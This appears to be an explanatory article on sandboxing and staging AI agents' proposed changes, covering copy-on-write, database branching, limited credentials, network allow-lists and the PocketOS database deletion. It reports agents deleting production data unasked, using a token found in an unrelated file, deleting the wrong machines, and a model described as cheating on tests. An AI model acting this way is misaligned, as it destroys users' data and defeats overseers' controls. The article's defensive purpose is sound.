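# Sandboxing and staging the changes AI agents propose before they reach production

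## What it means to stage an agent's change

Staging a change means preparing and recording it without applying it to the live system. When an AI agent prepares the change, a person, or a rule that people have set in advance, decides whether it takes effect. Staging is usually combined with sandboxing, in which the agent works in an isolated environment where its actions cannot alter the live system. Software teams have handled one another's changes this way for decades. The same methods now apply to language models that edit files, run database commands and reconfigure servers, because one wrong command on a live system can destroy data within seconds.

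### Agents and tool calls

A language model by itself produces text. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell (a computer's command line), a database client or the programming interface of an online service. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses nearly the same definition but says there is no agreed one. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists writing and debugging code, managing email and calendars, and shopping as tasks for agents.

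The model does not act on any of these systems directly. A developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. When a task needs a tool, the model outputs a structured request, called a tool call, that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The developer's program reads the request, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which may respond with another tool call. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes this loop and notes that Anthropic's servers run a few tools, such as web search.

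Suppose a customer emails a shop to correct an address. The agent reads the email and outputs a call to an "update customer" tool with the customer's number and new street. The shop's program turns the call into a database command and logs in with a credential, meaning a password or key. If the credential opens the live database, the live record changes. But the program could instead run the command against a copy, or save the request for someone to review. The model's output is the same in all three cases, so the outcome depends on the program's code and credential, both of which people control.

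### Development, staging and production

Production is the set of live systems and data that users depend on. Most software organisations prepare changes in separate environments before releasing them to production. Programmers write and try out changes in a development environment, often a single machine. Testers then check them in one or more test environments. The last tests before release run in a staging environment, which resembles production as closely as the budget allows. Changes move through these environments in order, though the names and number of environments vary between organisations.

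Some staging environments are not sandboxes because they connect to production databases or services, so a write from one changes live data. Agents can also confuse environments. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live environment for the test one and destroyed the database, and that backups restored only part of the data.

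### Isolation and deferral

Sandboxing and staging rest on separate ideas, isolation and deferral, though people often use the terms as if they were one safeguard. With isolation, the agent acts freely on a copy, while with deferral, the system records the agent's write and applies it to production later or not at all. Either can exist without the other, as the shop's address correction shows.

With isolation alone, the shop gives the agent a copy of the customer database and the agent runs its update there. The live record is safe but still wrong, and the customer's parcels keep going to the old house until somebody copies the correction to the live database. That may not be simple. If the agent also tidied the postcodes of 900 other customers, the copy now holds 901 changes and no record of which one the shop asked for. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of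 sandboxes in general, arguing that a sandbox protects the host machine but does not define which of its outputs should reach the real system.

With deferral alone, there is no copy. The agent reads the live record, and its "update customer" tool only saves an entry with the old street, the new street and the email that prompted the change. A clerk approves the entry and a program applies it, without anyone having tried the change out first. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate of this kind, which holds each write and checks it before it runs. If the check flags a problem, the gate discards the write and the model tries again with feedback. After two such revisions, the next proposal goes through unchecked. That keeps the agent from getting stuck, but a gate in front of production should end by refusing the change or calling a person.

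Deferral also has a less obvious drawback. Until a deferred update is applied, the live record still shows the old street, so an agent that prints a shipping label in the meantime will print the wrong one. Chen and colleagues deal with this by combining the two ideas. Their system, Cordon, sends local writes to a shadow copy, where the agent can read them back, and holds outward actions such as messages in an outbox. It then examines the whole task before it commits or discards everything. In one of their examples, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks reasonable alone, so the leak is visible only when all three are examined together.

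Chen and colleagues found that Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect in 45 risky workflows, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. They adapted those defences themselves, so the result is better evidence that Cordon's mechanism works than of how much it improves on existing defences.

### The path from draft to promotion

A full staging process uses both ideas and runs in this order:

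1. Copy production, or read it. The agent gets a copy of the data it needs, or permission to read and nothing more. The system notes the base version, which is the version of production that the agent started from. This step does not detect mistakes, but it keeps the later ones away from users.
2. Draft. The agent makes its change on the copy or writes it out as a draft. Wrong turns and half-finished edits stay here.
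3. Test. Automated checks catch a change that breaks something, such as a postcode that the delivery system rejects. They will not catch a perfectly valid address on the wrong customer's record.
4. Record the proposal. The system saves the exact change, the base version, the test results and the reason for the change. A comparison of the copy with the base version exposes stray edits, including any that the agent left out of its own summary.
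5. Review. A person or a rule approves, amends or rejects the proposed change. Review is there to catch the change that works and that nobody wanted.
6. Promote. A program outside the agent's control applies the approved change to production. Before it does, it confirms that the change is the one the reviewer saw and that production has not moved on in a way that matters.
7. Check. Somebody, or an automated monitor, looks at production afterwards. This catches faults that the copy could not show, because no copy matches production in every respect.
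8. Back out if needed. A rollback restores the earlier saved state. Where that is impossible, as with a parcel already on its way, the shop needs compensation: a new action that offsets the old one, such as a second shipment. Backing out limits the damage from whatever slipped past the other steps.

The early steps can take very little time and storage. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang, 2026) describes a file system that gives each attempt its own copy-on-write workspace, which stores only what the attempt changes. Creating a workspace takes under 350 microseconds, regardless of the size of the original. An agent can try several solutions side by side, and when one commits, the system invalidates the rest.

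The step from review to production is easier to get wrong when an agent proposes the change. Programmers commonly submit work as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of edits into the main code. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that the person who approved a merge used to hold the credential needed to carry it out, so approving and merging happened together. An agent's process may now hold that credential while a human reviews the edits elsewhere, so the merge can go ahead without approval. They propose giving the credential only to a small separate program that acts only if a stored approval matches the exact content, the policy in force and the steps the workflow actually took. They replayed 271,035 records of past reviews, translations and writing suggestions to show that such approvals can be reconstructed, but they did not compare the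 design with an approval system in real use.

Approvals also go stale. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a data snapshot as fit for promotion, but the snapshot's version number changes before the agent acts. Promotion is still safe if a routine audit caused the change, but not if a failed validation did. A simple comparison of version numbers blocks promotion in both cases. Similarly, in the shop example, a new phone number on the customer's record should not hold up the address correction, but a second house move should. The check at promotion therefore has to test the facts that the approval relied on, and somebody has to write those facts down beforehand.

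Each part of this path is older than AI agents. Version control, the software that tracks every edit to a body of code, gave programmers a private working copy, an exact list of differences and a point where colleagues could refuse a merge. Test environments let them make mistakes without affecting production. Database transactions group writes so that either all take effect or none do, and both Cordon and Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, borrow from them openly. Change control, the procedure IT departments use to govern work on live systems, contributed the written request, the named approver and the plan for undoing the change.

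### Why agents raise the stakes

Human administrators delete databases too, but an agent can do it faster than a supervisor can interrupt. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts how an agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relays an allegation about another agent that, if accurate, works out at more than 460 files a second.

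Agents also take many actions, and people stop approving each one. In the coding product Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. The agent's median stretch of uninterrupted work was about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, and Anthropic reads this as a change in the style of supervision rather than neglect. That reading is fair, but an interruption comes after an action has started, which is fine for an edit to a draft but too late for a deletion that takes seconds. Staging lets a person review one finished proposal instead of several hundred steps.

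Not every step needs to be staged. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. The figure is limited because Claude classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo.

Agents also act on confident guesses. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, running without a sandbox, mishandled a variable that points to a user's home directory and wiped the directory in what the company called "a handful" of cases. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes OpenAI's diagnosis of a wider pattern, which combines "overeagerness to complete the task" with too permissive a reading of instructions. nocode.tech describes a case from the same OpenAI document in which the model was told to delete three virtual machines,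 could not find them, and deleted three others. These anecdotes don't show how often such errors happen.

Failure rates do seem to be falling. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's published tests, reports that failures on a test of destructive actions in production fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic wrote that the later Mythos 5 still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals. Even if better models make accidents rarer, an agent that makes thousands of calls can still cause one.

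Writing "never touch production" in an agent's prompt, the text that sets out its instructions, does not prevent the agent from doing so. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models a list of rules at the start of a simulated debugging session and measured how well they kept following them. One model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed a prohibition 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. It kept following a rule to include a certain reference number throughout, so a supervisor who watched for the number would have noticed nothing wrong. The prohibition concerned bullet points, and Gamage concedes that nobody has yet tested whether compliance with real security rules declines at the same rate. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, barely declined at all. Still, a rule whose effect depends on the model and the length of the conversation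 is an unreliable safeguard, whereas a credential that cannot write to production works equally well at turn 5 and turn 500. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes permission gates and strict tool definitions as a move from "fragile text prompts to enforceable interfaces."

### The rival design

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose letting the agent act on the real system at once and relying on undo. They argue that people judge results more easily than code, so the human check should come after the action. Where no undo exists, they would limit what the agent may do, for instance by letting it read email but not send it. They add that a container, a common form of sandbox, is little help when the user wants the agent to change the actual machine. With this design, the agent's work does not have to wait for approval, but undo may require the system to keep several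 versions of its state, which Patil and colleagues concede can take a lot of memory and computing power.

Undo works best on files. The agent system in *L3M* (2026) saves a file's old contents before each write, so it can treat the write as low-risk. But undo also depends on noticing that something went wrong. Yan's system takes a snapshot before each risky command and restores it if the command reports an error, so a command that records the wrong street address without reporting an error counts as a success. Yan also acknowledges that restoring a snapshot can't undo a request already sent to an outside service.

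A reviewer who finds outcomes easier to judge than code does not need the agent to change production first. The reviewer can check the outcome on a copy, where the customer's record shows the new street while production still holds the old one.

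## Copying files, machines and databases into a sandbox

An agent testing five fixes needs five copies of the system, and it may need new ones after each failed attempt. Production systems are large, so whether this is practical depends on how the sandbox copies them. The simplest method is to duplicate everything in advance, but most newer systems duplicate only what the agent changes.

### The cost of a full copy

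Yan's fault-tolerant sandbox takes a snapshot before each risky command by copying the entire project folder. It skips the copy for commands that only read files, and it uses a blacklist to block the most destructive commands. Yan tested this on a 250 MB folder with 10 scenarios and 80 attempts, using a tiny model of about 26 million parameters. Every attempt ended as intended, with the command executed, blocked, rolled back or committed.

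Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. The 1.8 seconds matches the paper's measurements, but the 14.5% does not. Installing a Python package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, which is 39% longer. Most of the delay comes from duplicating the folder, so it grows with the folder's size. At the same rate, copying a 25 GB project would add about three minutes to every risky command.

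### How copy-on-write works

Copy-on-write postpones the copying until somebody changes something, and then copies only the part that changed. Suppose the shop's customer database fills a million blocks of 4 KB each on a disk. An agent gets its own branch, meaning a named version that starts from production and that the agent can change independently:

1. Create the branch. The system gives the branch a reference to production's current list of blocks. It copies no customer data.
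2. Read. When the agent looks up a customer, the branch follows the list to the same block that production uses.
3. Write. When the agent changes a street, the system copies the one block that holds the record, edits the copy and points the branch to it. Production still points to the original.
4. Write in production. When a clerk edits a different record in the live database, production gets the new block and the branch keeps the old one.
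5. Discard. If the agent's change was a mistake, the system drops the branch and frees its private blocks.

After one edit, the branch stores 4 KB of its own data and shares the other 4 GB with the original. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the saving on a 100 GB table in MatrixOne, a database that most of them develop. A copy-on-write clone took 0.2 seconds and 314 KB of storage, while inserting the same rows into a new table took 115 seconds and 34 GB.

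Copy-on-write saves storage only while the agent changes little of the data. An agent that rewrites every row of a database ends up creating a full copy anyway. The size of the copied unit also matters, because a system that copies whole files will duplicate a large file to record a one-line edit.

### Files

Linux can apply copy-on-write to folders with an overlay file system, which stacks one writable layer on top of read-only layers and shows programs a single merged folder. When a program edits a file from a lower layer, Linux copies the file into the top layer and changes the copy. By default, it copies the entire file. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the layers on a disk format that can share 4 KB blocks between files, so an edit duplicates only the blocks it changes.

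Reads slow down as layers pile up. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) timed reads of a 1 MB file that the branch had not yet copied. A read took about 1.3 milliseconds with no extra layers and 5.7 milliseconds with 50, because Linux had to search down through the layers.

Programmers who run several coding agents at once more often use worktrees, a feature of the version-control program Git. A worktree is an additional working folder attached to a repository. Each worktree has its own branch and current files, but all of them share one store of past versions. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends one worktree per agent but warns that worktrees separate only code. The agents still share databases, network ports and outside services unless somebody separates those too, so two agents in different worktrees can run tests that empty the same database.

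Worktrees can also share permissions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code blocks an agent in a worktree from editing files in the main folder. But if the user approves a shell command in one worktree and ticks "don't ask again", the approval usually applies in every worktree of the repository.

Studies disagree on how much worktrees improve agents' work. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared worktrees with a shared folder in which a manager agent told the others to stay out of one another's files. On the coding benchmark Commit0-Lite, agents scored 59.1% with worktrees and 56.1% with the shared folder. On PaperBench, they scored 63.3% and 55.5%, while a single agent scored 57.2%. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) found almost no difference on Commit0-Lite. It argues that worktrees delay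 conflicts until the merge, when incompatible decisions have already spread across many files. Both studies scored completed work and did not measure how much damage worktrees prevent.

### Running machines

If a program is still running, the sandbox has to save the files and the program's memory at the same moment, as a checkpoint, and restore them together. An agent's Python session, for example, may hold open files, loaded data and the results of earlier steps in memory. If the sandbox restores only the files, the session keeps using data from file contents that are no longer on disk.

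Older tools do this slowly because they save far more than has changed. CRIU, the standard Linux tool, writes a program's memory to disk and rebuilds the program from it later. A virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, can save its whole state. Both can save incrementally, but this still takes hundreds of milliseconds. CRIU also needs a full checkpoint after every restore, a step that *Planarian* (2026) removes for agents that often return to an earlier state.

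Dong and colleagues found that, on bug-fixing tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, one agent step altered 12.2% of the process's memory on average and about 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox, their sandbox, saves only those differences at each checkpoint. For files, it freezes the current writable layer and puts an empty one on top. For memory, it uses fork, a Linux operation that creates a second process sharing the first one's memory by copy-on-write, and keeps the second process suspended as a template. To roll back, DeltaBox kills the current process, switches back to the earlier stack of layers and forks the template. It also writes a copy of the process to disk in the background, in case it has to evict the template to free memory.

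| Method | Checkpoint | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files and rerun earlier commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machines) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B (virtual machines) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

These are averages from Dong and colleagues' replays of recorded searches on their own server. DeltaBox does its 10.83 milliseconds of checkpoint work while the agent waits for the model's next response, so this doesn't delay the agent. A rollback from the disk copy takes 9.29 milliseconds. Over whole searches, DeltaBox added 1–2% to the time the model and its actions took, whereas E2B added 64–86%.

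Part of that speed comes from weaker separation. E2B and CubeSandbox usually give each branch its own virtual machine, while DeltaBox runs many branches inside one. Those branches share the operating system kernel and every file outside the task folder, and DeltaBox checkpoints neither. If an agent changes a system setting, the change affects the other branches and remains after a rollback. Templates also use memory. Without limits, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints.

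Huang and colleagues' system, TClone, extends copy-on-write to a whole live desktop, including its browser tabs, windows and clipboard. It runs the desktop inside a container. To fork the desktop, TClone briefly pauses the container, records its process tree, rebuilds the tree in a second container and lets the two containers share memory until one writes to it. In one test, the desktop had 168 running processes, and each branch would have duplicated about 2 GB of memory without this sharing. Making sixteen clones took about 10 seconds, compared with more than 50 seconds using CRIU. On two computer-use benchmarks, agents finished up to 1.9 times faster than with cloned virtual machines and up to 1.5 times faster than with CRIU.

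A forked desktop cannot keep its connections to outside servers, because a server would treat both copies as the same client. TClone closes those connections and makes each branch open its own. When the task is done, it either promotes one entire branch or merges selected files into the user's desktop. It can't take back an email that a branch has already sent.

### Databases

A branch keeps the shop agent's 900 stray postcode edits out of production, but somebody still has to separate them from the one address correction. This requires two more database operations, diff and merge.

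Git4Data adds both to SQL, the standard database language. Its diff gives the same result as counting every row in the old version as minus one and every row in the new version as plus one, so identical rows cancel out and only the differences remain. The database reads only the data written since the two versions split. With 1,000 rows changed in the 100 GB table, the diff took 0.19 seconds, while comparing the full tables took 316 seconds. The diff is slower on tables whose rows lack a unique identifier, taking 22.5 seconds for 10,000 changes.

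The merge compares the branch and production with the version they both started from. If only one side changed a row, the merge keeps that change. If both sides changed it differently, the merge follows the policy the user chose, which can be to stop, keep production's row or take the branch's row. Stopping is the safe choice for an agent's work because it brings the conflict to a person's attention.

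A merge by rows can be too strict or too lenient. It reports an unnecessary conflict when two branches edit different columns of the same customer's record. But if the shop may have only one default warehouse and two branches each mark a different one as the default, the merge accepts both edits because they are in different rows, and this breaks the rule. Gou and colleagues list this kind of error among their open problems.

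An ordinary database transaction also hides edits until the program commits them, but it is a poor substitute for a branch. Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) explain in *BranchBench* that a transaction gives the agent a single line of attempts, with no named versions to compare, and that one left open for hours stops the database from clearing out old data. Some applications instead mark rows as provisional inside the live database, a method better grouped with draft records.

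Ang and colleagues built BranchBench to test databases under the load that agents create. It has five workloads: software development, reproducing a failure, data cleaning, tree search (trying many sequences of actions and extending the promising ones) and simulation. In each, agents create a branch, change it, query the result and sometimes delete it. The simulation opens 1,000 branches. None of the tested databases finished all five workloads within the two-hour limit.

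Neon and Dolt, the two most capable systems, failed for opposite reasons. Neon starts a separate server for each branch, which makes queries fast, but its hosted service allows only 20 live branches. It completed 25 of 100 steps in software development and 33 of 1,000 in tree search. Dolt keeps all branches in one process and stores data as a tree of small pieces, much as Git does. It finished the first three workloads, but its reads slowed down as branches and edits accumulated, and it stopped at 170 of 1,000 steps in tree search. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one, but Dolt's reads were up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's. Ang and colleagues ran Dolt on their own server and reached Neon over a network, which accounts for some of Neon's delay.

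Plain PostgreSQL transactions did finish two workloads, failure reproduction and simulation, because those discard each branch as soon as the agent has evaluated it. The difficulty is keeping many branches alive at once. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) explains that database branches were first used by developers, who keep a few for a long time, whereas a tree search may need hundreds or thousands.

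Git4Data suggests that a different design can handle these workloads. Gou and colleagues ran all five on about 47 million rows. Four finished 8 to 18 times faster than on Dolt. The fifth, a simulation with 1,000 agents, took 400 seconds, while Dolt did not finish in two hours. But Gou and colleagues were testing their own database, and their tree search used five agents with 20 steps each, while BranchBench specifies ten agents with 100 steps each. With 1,000 agents, the shared processors and disks became the bottleneck.

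Many tasks also use more than one kind of storage. In *Chronos* (2026), a single branch covers source files, database records and a search index, and merging the branch makes the changes visible in all three at once. Otherwise an agent could publish a new product description while the shop's search engine still returned the old one.

### Publishing many tables at once

The same problem arises inside a single system when programs calculate some tables from others. Suppose the shop runs a data pipeline every night, a chain of calculations that builds a sales table from the day's orders, a revenue table from sales and a forecast from revenue. The tables sit in a lakehouse, which stores them as files in cloud storage and keeps a catalogue of which files belong to which table. If the pipeline crashes after writing the sales table, production has today's sales beside yesterday's revenue and forecast.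 Each table is valid by itself, but together they are inconsistent, and other programs may already be reading them.

Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GitLake*, describe how Bauplan, a commercial lakehouse that the team develops, prevents this. They start from Iceberg, an existing table format that saves a new snapshot of a table at each write and guarantees that readers never see a single table half-written. GitLake extends the guarantee to the whole lakehouse:

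1. Each write creates a commit, which maps every table in the lakehouse to its snapshot at that moment. The commit also records which commit came before it.
2. A branch is a movable pointer to a commit, so creating one copies no data.
3. When somebody runs a pipeline on production, GitLake opens a temporary branch and the pipeline writes its tables there.
4. If every step succeeds, GitLake merges the temporary branch into production with one update to the catalogue. Readers see all the new tables at once.
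5. If a step fails, GitLake does not merge. Production keeps yesterday's consistent tables, and the temporary branch stays open so that someone can find the fault.

Old commits also serve as backups. If an agent deletes a table, an earlier commit still points to its snapshot, and one command brings it back. An agent can also work on a longer-lived branch and leave a person to merge it into production.

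In Bauplan's production records, 95% of branch creations took no more than about 80 milliseconds, and about ten in every 100,000 attempted merges hit a conflict. Both figures come from Bauplan's own team, and the conflict rate depends on how its customers work. Code generates their tables, so a conflict arises only when two people or agents change the code at the same time. A table of live orders, which thousands of shoppers write to directly, could produce far more conflicts.

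Sheng and colleagues also found a flaw in their own design. They described the design in Alloy, a language for modelling a system so that a program can search its possible states for ones that break a rule, and found a sequence of steps that leaves production inconsistent.

Monday's run succeeds, and production holds Monday's sales, revenue and forecast. Tuesday's run writes new sales to its temporary branch and crashes. Production is unaffected, as intended, but the temporary branch is still open and holds Tuesday's sales alongside Monday's revenue and forecast. A second agent wants the latest sales figures, so it creates its own branch from the failed one, adds a small table and merges into production. The merge brings over every table update that production lacks, including Tuesday's sales. Nobody has changed sales in production since Monday, so there is no conflict. Production ends up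 with Tuesday's sales and Monday's revenue and forecast, the half-finished state that the temporary branch was supposed to keep out of production.

Each operation worked correctly. The merge published everything at once, as promised, but nothing checked that what it published came from a complete run. GitLake could forbid branches from other branches, but Sheng and colleagues hesitate to do so because such branches are useful. For example, an agent could start from the failed run, fix the bug and calculate only revenue and forecast, without repeating the sales step. Sheng and colleagues leave the solution to future work. One option would be to allow a branch from a failed run but refuse to merge it until a run has rebuilt every table that depends on the new data. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, a related paper on Bauplan by Sheng, Montana and colleagues (2026), argues for designs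 in which many invalid states cannot occur, but the counterexample shows that Bauplan has not yet ruled this one out.

### Storage, personal data and ageing copies

A branch that takes up almost no storage when it is created can take up much more if it is kept. MatrixOne never deletes data that a named snapshot refers to, so a forgotten snapshot preserves old rows long after production has replaced them. Neon has to keep its log of past changes for as long as any branch depends on it, and Dolt keeps the history even of deleted branches. After BranchBench's software-development workload, Neon reported 4.0 GB of extra storage and Dolt 93 MB. Ang and colleagues trust that comparison only to the nearest order of magnitude, because Neon updates its storage figures once an hour and had finished only a quarter of the steps. Giving every branch an expiry date would limit the build-up.

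Copying production data also creates privacy risks. If a customer asks the shop to erase their record, deleting it from production leaves it in every earlier snapshot. A new branch contains the same names, addresses and phone numbers as production, and the agent can read them and may send them to an outside service. A forked desktop can also carry over login cookies and keys, so TClone limits each branch to the files a person needed when using the same application.

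The usual remedy for databases is masking, which replaces personal details with invented ones before anyone uses the copy. Masking a clone reduces the space saved by copy-on-write, because changing the name in every row makes the system write new data for the entire table, and the 314 KB clone grows towards a full copy. Masking one copy and creating all the agents' branches from it uses less storage.

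Masked data must also never return to production. A merge like Git4Data's would treat a masked row as one that only the branch has changed, and would write the invented name into production without reporting a conflict. The shop should instead compare the agent's branch with the masked copy it came from, and apply only those differences to production.

Copies also go out of date. Customers place orders and clerks correct records while the agent works, so replacing the live table with the agent's version would erase those changes. A three-way merge keeps both sets of changes as long as the table's structure stays the same. If somebody adds or removes a column, Git4Data may be unable to compare the two versions, a problem Gou and colleagues have not solved for long-lived branches. A shop that masks its copy once a month also gives its agents data up to a month old, including the old addresses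 of customers who have moved.

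## Keeping production credentials and networks out of the sandbox

A copy protects production only if the agent cannot reach the original. Suppose the shop gives its agent a private branch of the customer database, but the project folder also contains an old settings file with the password to the live database. The agent can do no harm on the branch, but if it finds the password and connects with it, its commands will run on the live database.

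To change production, an agent needs a credential that production accepts and a network connection to production. Removing either one is enough in principle, but removing both is safer because people sometimes leave passwords in the sandbox or misconfigure networks.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records, and it hosted its systems on Railway, a cloud platform. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. Jer Crane, the company's founder, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours after the production data was deleted.

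The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token, a string of characters that a program uses instead of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting storage. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database and, according to Crane, its backups.

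When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model writes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action. Crane also says the project's rules and Cursor's own instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user requested them.

Several controls could have interrupted this chain:

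| Link in the chain | Control that would have broken it |
|---|---|
| The agent responded to a login problem with a deletion | A delete tool that only files a request for a person to decide |
| The token was in a file the agent could read | A sandbox containing only the files and secrets the task needs |
| The token could delete production storage | A token limited to domain settings |
| The token still worked long after its original use | An expiry time |
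| The agent could contact Railway's programming interface | A blocked network with a list of allowed hosts |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | A waiting period, or confirmation by a person through a separate channel |
| The backups were in the same volume | Backups in an account that the token could not reach |

The delete tool is an effective safeguard only in combination with the other controls, because an agent that can use a shell and find a powerful token can delete things without the tool.

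### Separate accounts and limited tokens

The simplest arrangement is to keep production and the sandboxes in separate accounts with the hosting company. A token from the sandbox account then gives no access to production, so a request that mistakenly names a production database fails.

The agent's code can move between environments without changing. On Replit, an online platform for building software with an agent, programs connect to their database through a setting called DATABASE_URL. Replit points this setting to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app, so the agent does not need the production value to test the program.

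Tokens within an account can give broad or narrow access. Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", able to do anything. Railway disputes this. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, which customers can narrow further to one environment. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

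Both accounts can be largely right, because these three kinds of token limit where a token works, while Crane also wanted to limit what a token could do there. PocketOS needed to manage web domains. If those domains belonged to the production environment, a token limited to production could still have deleted the production volume, unless Railway also restricted the token to domain settings. Abdelwahab describes finer permissions, but for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

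Tokens should also expire. A program outside the sandbox can issue a new token for each task, so that one left in a file is useless a day later. Abdelwahab recommends a Railway service that does this for agents. A person signs in through a browser and chooses the workspaces and projects the agent may use, and the service issues short-lived tokens without storing any on disk. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and a project may contain both staging and production, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" because the service offers only predefined tools. Tokens also need narrow permissions, because even one that expires in five minutes lasts long enough for a deletion like the PocketOS one, which took nine seconds.

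### Blocking the network

A sandbox with no network connection cannot reach production even if it contains the right password. But most coding agents need to download software packages or call test services, so the usual compromise is to allow outgoing connections only to a short list of hosts.

For the shop, the list of allowed destinations might contain a package library, the test version of a payment service and the server that holds the agent's branch. The live database is not on the list, so the agent can't connect to it even with the password. The list also makes it harder for the agent to send customers' details to an outside service. A firewall or a proxy (a relay that forwards only approved requests) has to enforce the list from outside the sandbox, because an agent with administrator rights inside the sandbox could change any rules kept there.

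A list of hosts is less useful when staging and production share an address. An agent that manages a staging environment through a hosting company's API needs access to that API, which may also accept commands for production. The list allows or blocks the whole host, so it can't block only the production commands.

The proxy can handle this if it also holds the token. The agent sends its request without a credential, and the proxy checks the operation and the target, adds the token and forwards the request, so the token never enters the sandbox. The shop can then let the agent restart a staging server but refuse every deletion. But somebody has to write these rules for each service and update them when the service changes.

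### Reading production without writing to it

Some tasks require current production data. For example, an agent investigating a missing order may not find it in last week's copy of the database. Replit lets its agent read production data through a read replica, a read-only copy that the system keeps up to date with the live database. Very recent changes can take a moment to appear.

Developers can also have the database enforce read-only access by giving the agent its own username with permission only to read. This is safer than a setting in the agent's software. The database tool Prisma, for example, lets developers mark a connection as read-only and then rejects edits made through it. But Madden (2026) admits in Prisma's own article, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, that no tool can stop a program that has the database's credentials from opening another connection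 and running any command.

Read-only access still exposes customers' personal data. It can also lead to write access if the agent reads passwords. Railway lets administrators restrict an environment so that other members cannot view its settings or logs, where passwords often appear. An agent using one of those members' logins should have the same restriction.

### A separate identity for promotion

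The agent should prepare a proposed change under one identity, and the change should be applied under another. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a separate merging program that does this for code. The same arrangement works for databases and servers if the agent cannot read the program's credential, edit its code or approve a proposal on a person's behalf.

Replit's agent can add or delete tables and columns in the development database but cannot modify the production database. When the user publishes the app, Replit works out the corresponding changes to production, flags any that could remove data, and applies them after the user approves. This protects production from a stray command by the agent, but not from a bad change that the user approves. If the agent deletes a column in development and the user approves the change without noticing the warning, publishing deletes the column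 from production too.

Madden describes a similar service that Prisma announced in July 2026 as "coming soon" for its hosted databases. It would run migrations, which are scripted changes to a database's structure, either by trying them on a copy of production and reporting the result or by backing up production and running them there. The agent would hold a token for requesting these operations instead of the database's administrator password.

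That is an improvement, but it separates the two identities only if the agent's token cannot be used to start the production run. If the token permits both operations, the agent can promote its own work. The same problem can arise with Railway's restricted environments, where members who cannot see the settings can still trigger a deployment by submitting code. If an agent uses one of their logins, the team needs another control, such as requiring a person to merge the code first.

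### Recovery at PocketOS

Crane wrote that after 30 hours Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the database, and that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment service was still billing them. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data.

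Later statements supersede that report. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes his message and describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab says the customer is back up with all its data. Both parties agree that Railway recovered the data, but the claim that nothing was missing depends on Railway's account. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains what happened to bookings made on the old backup in the meantime.

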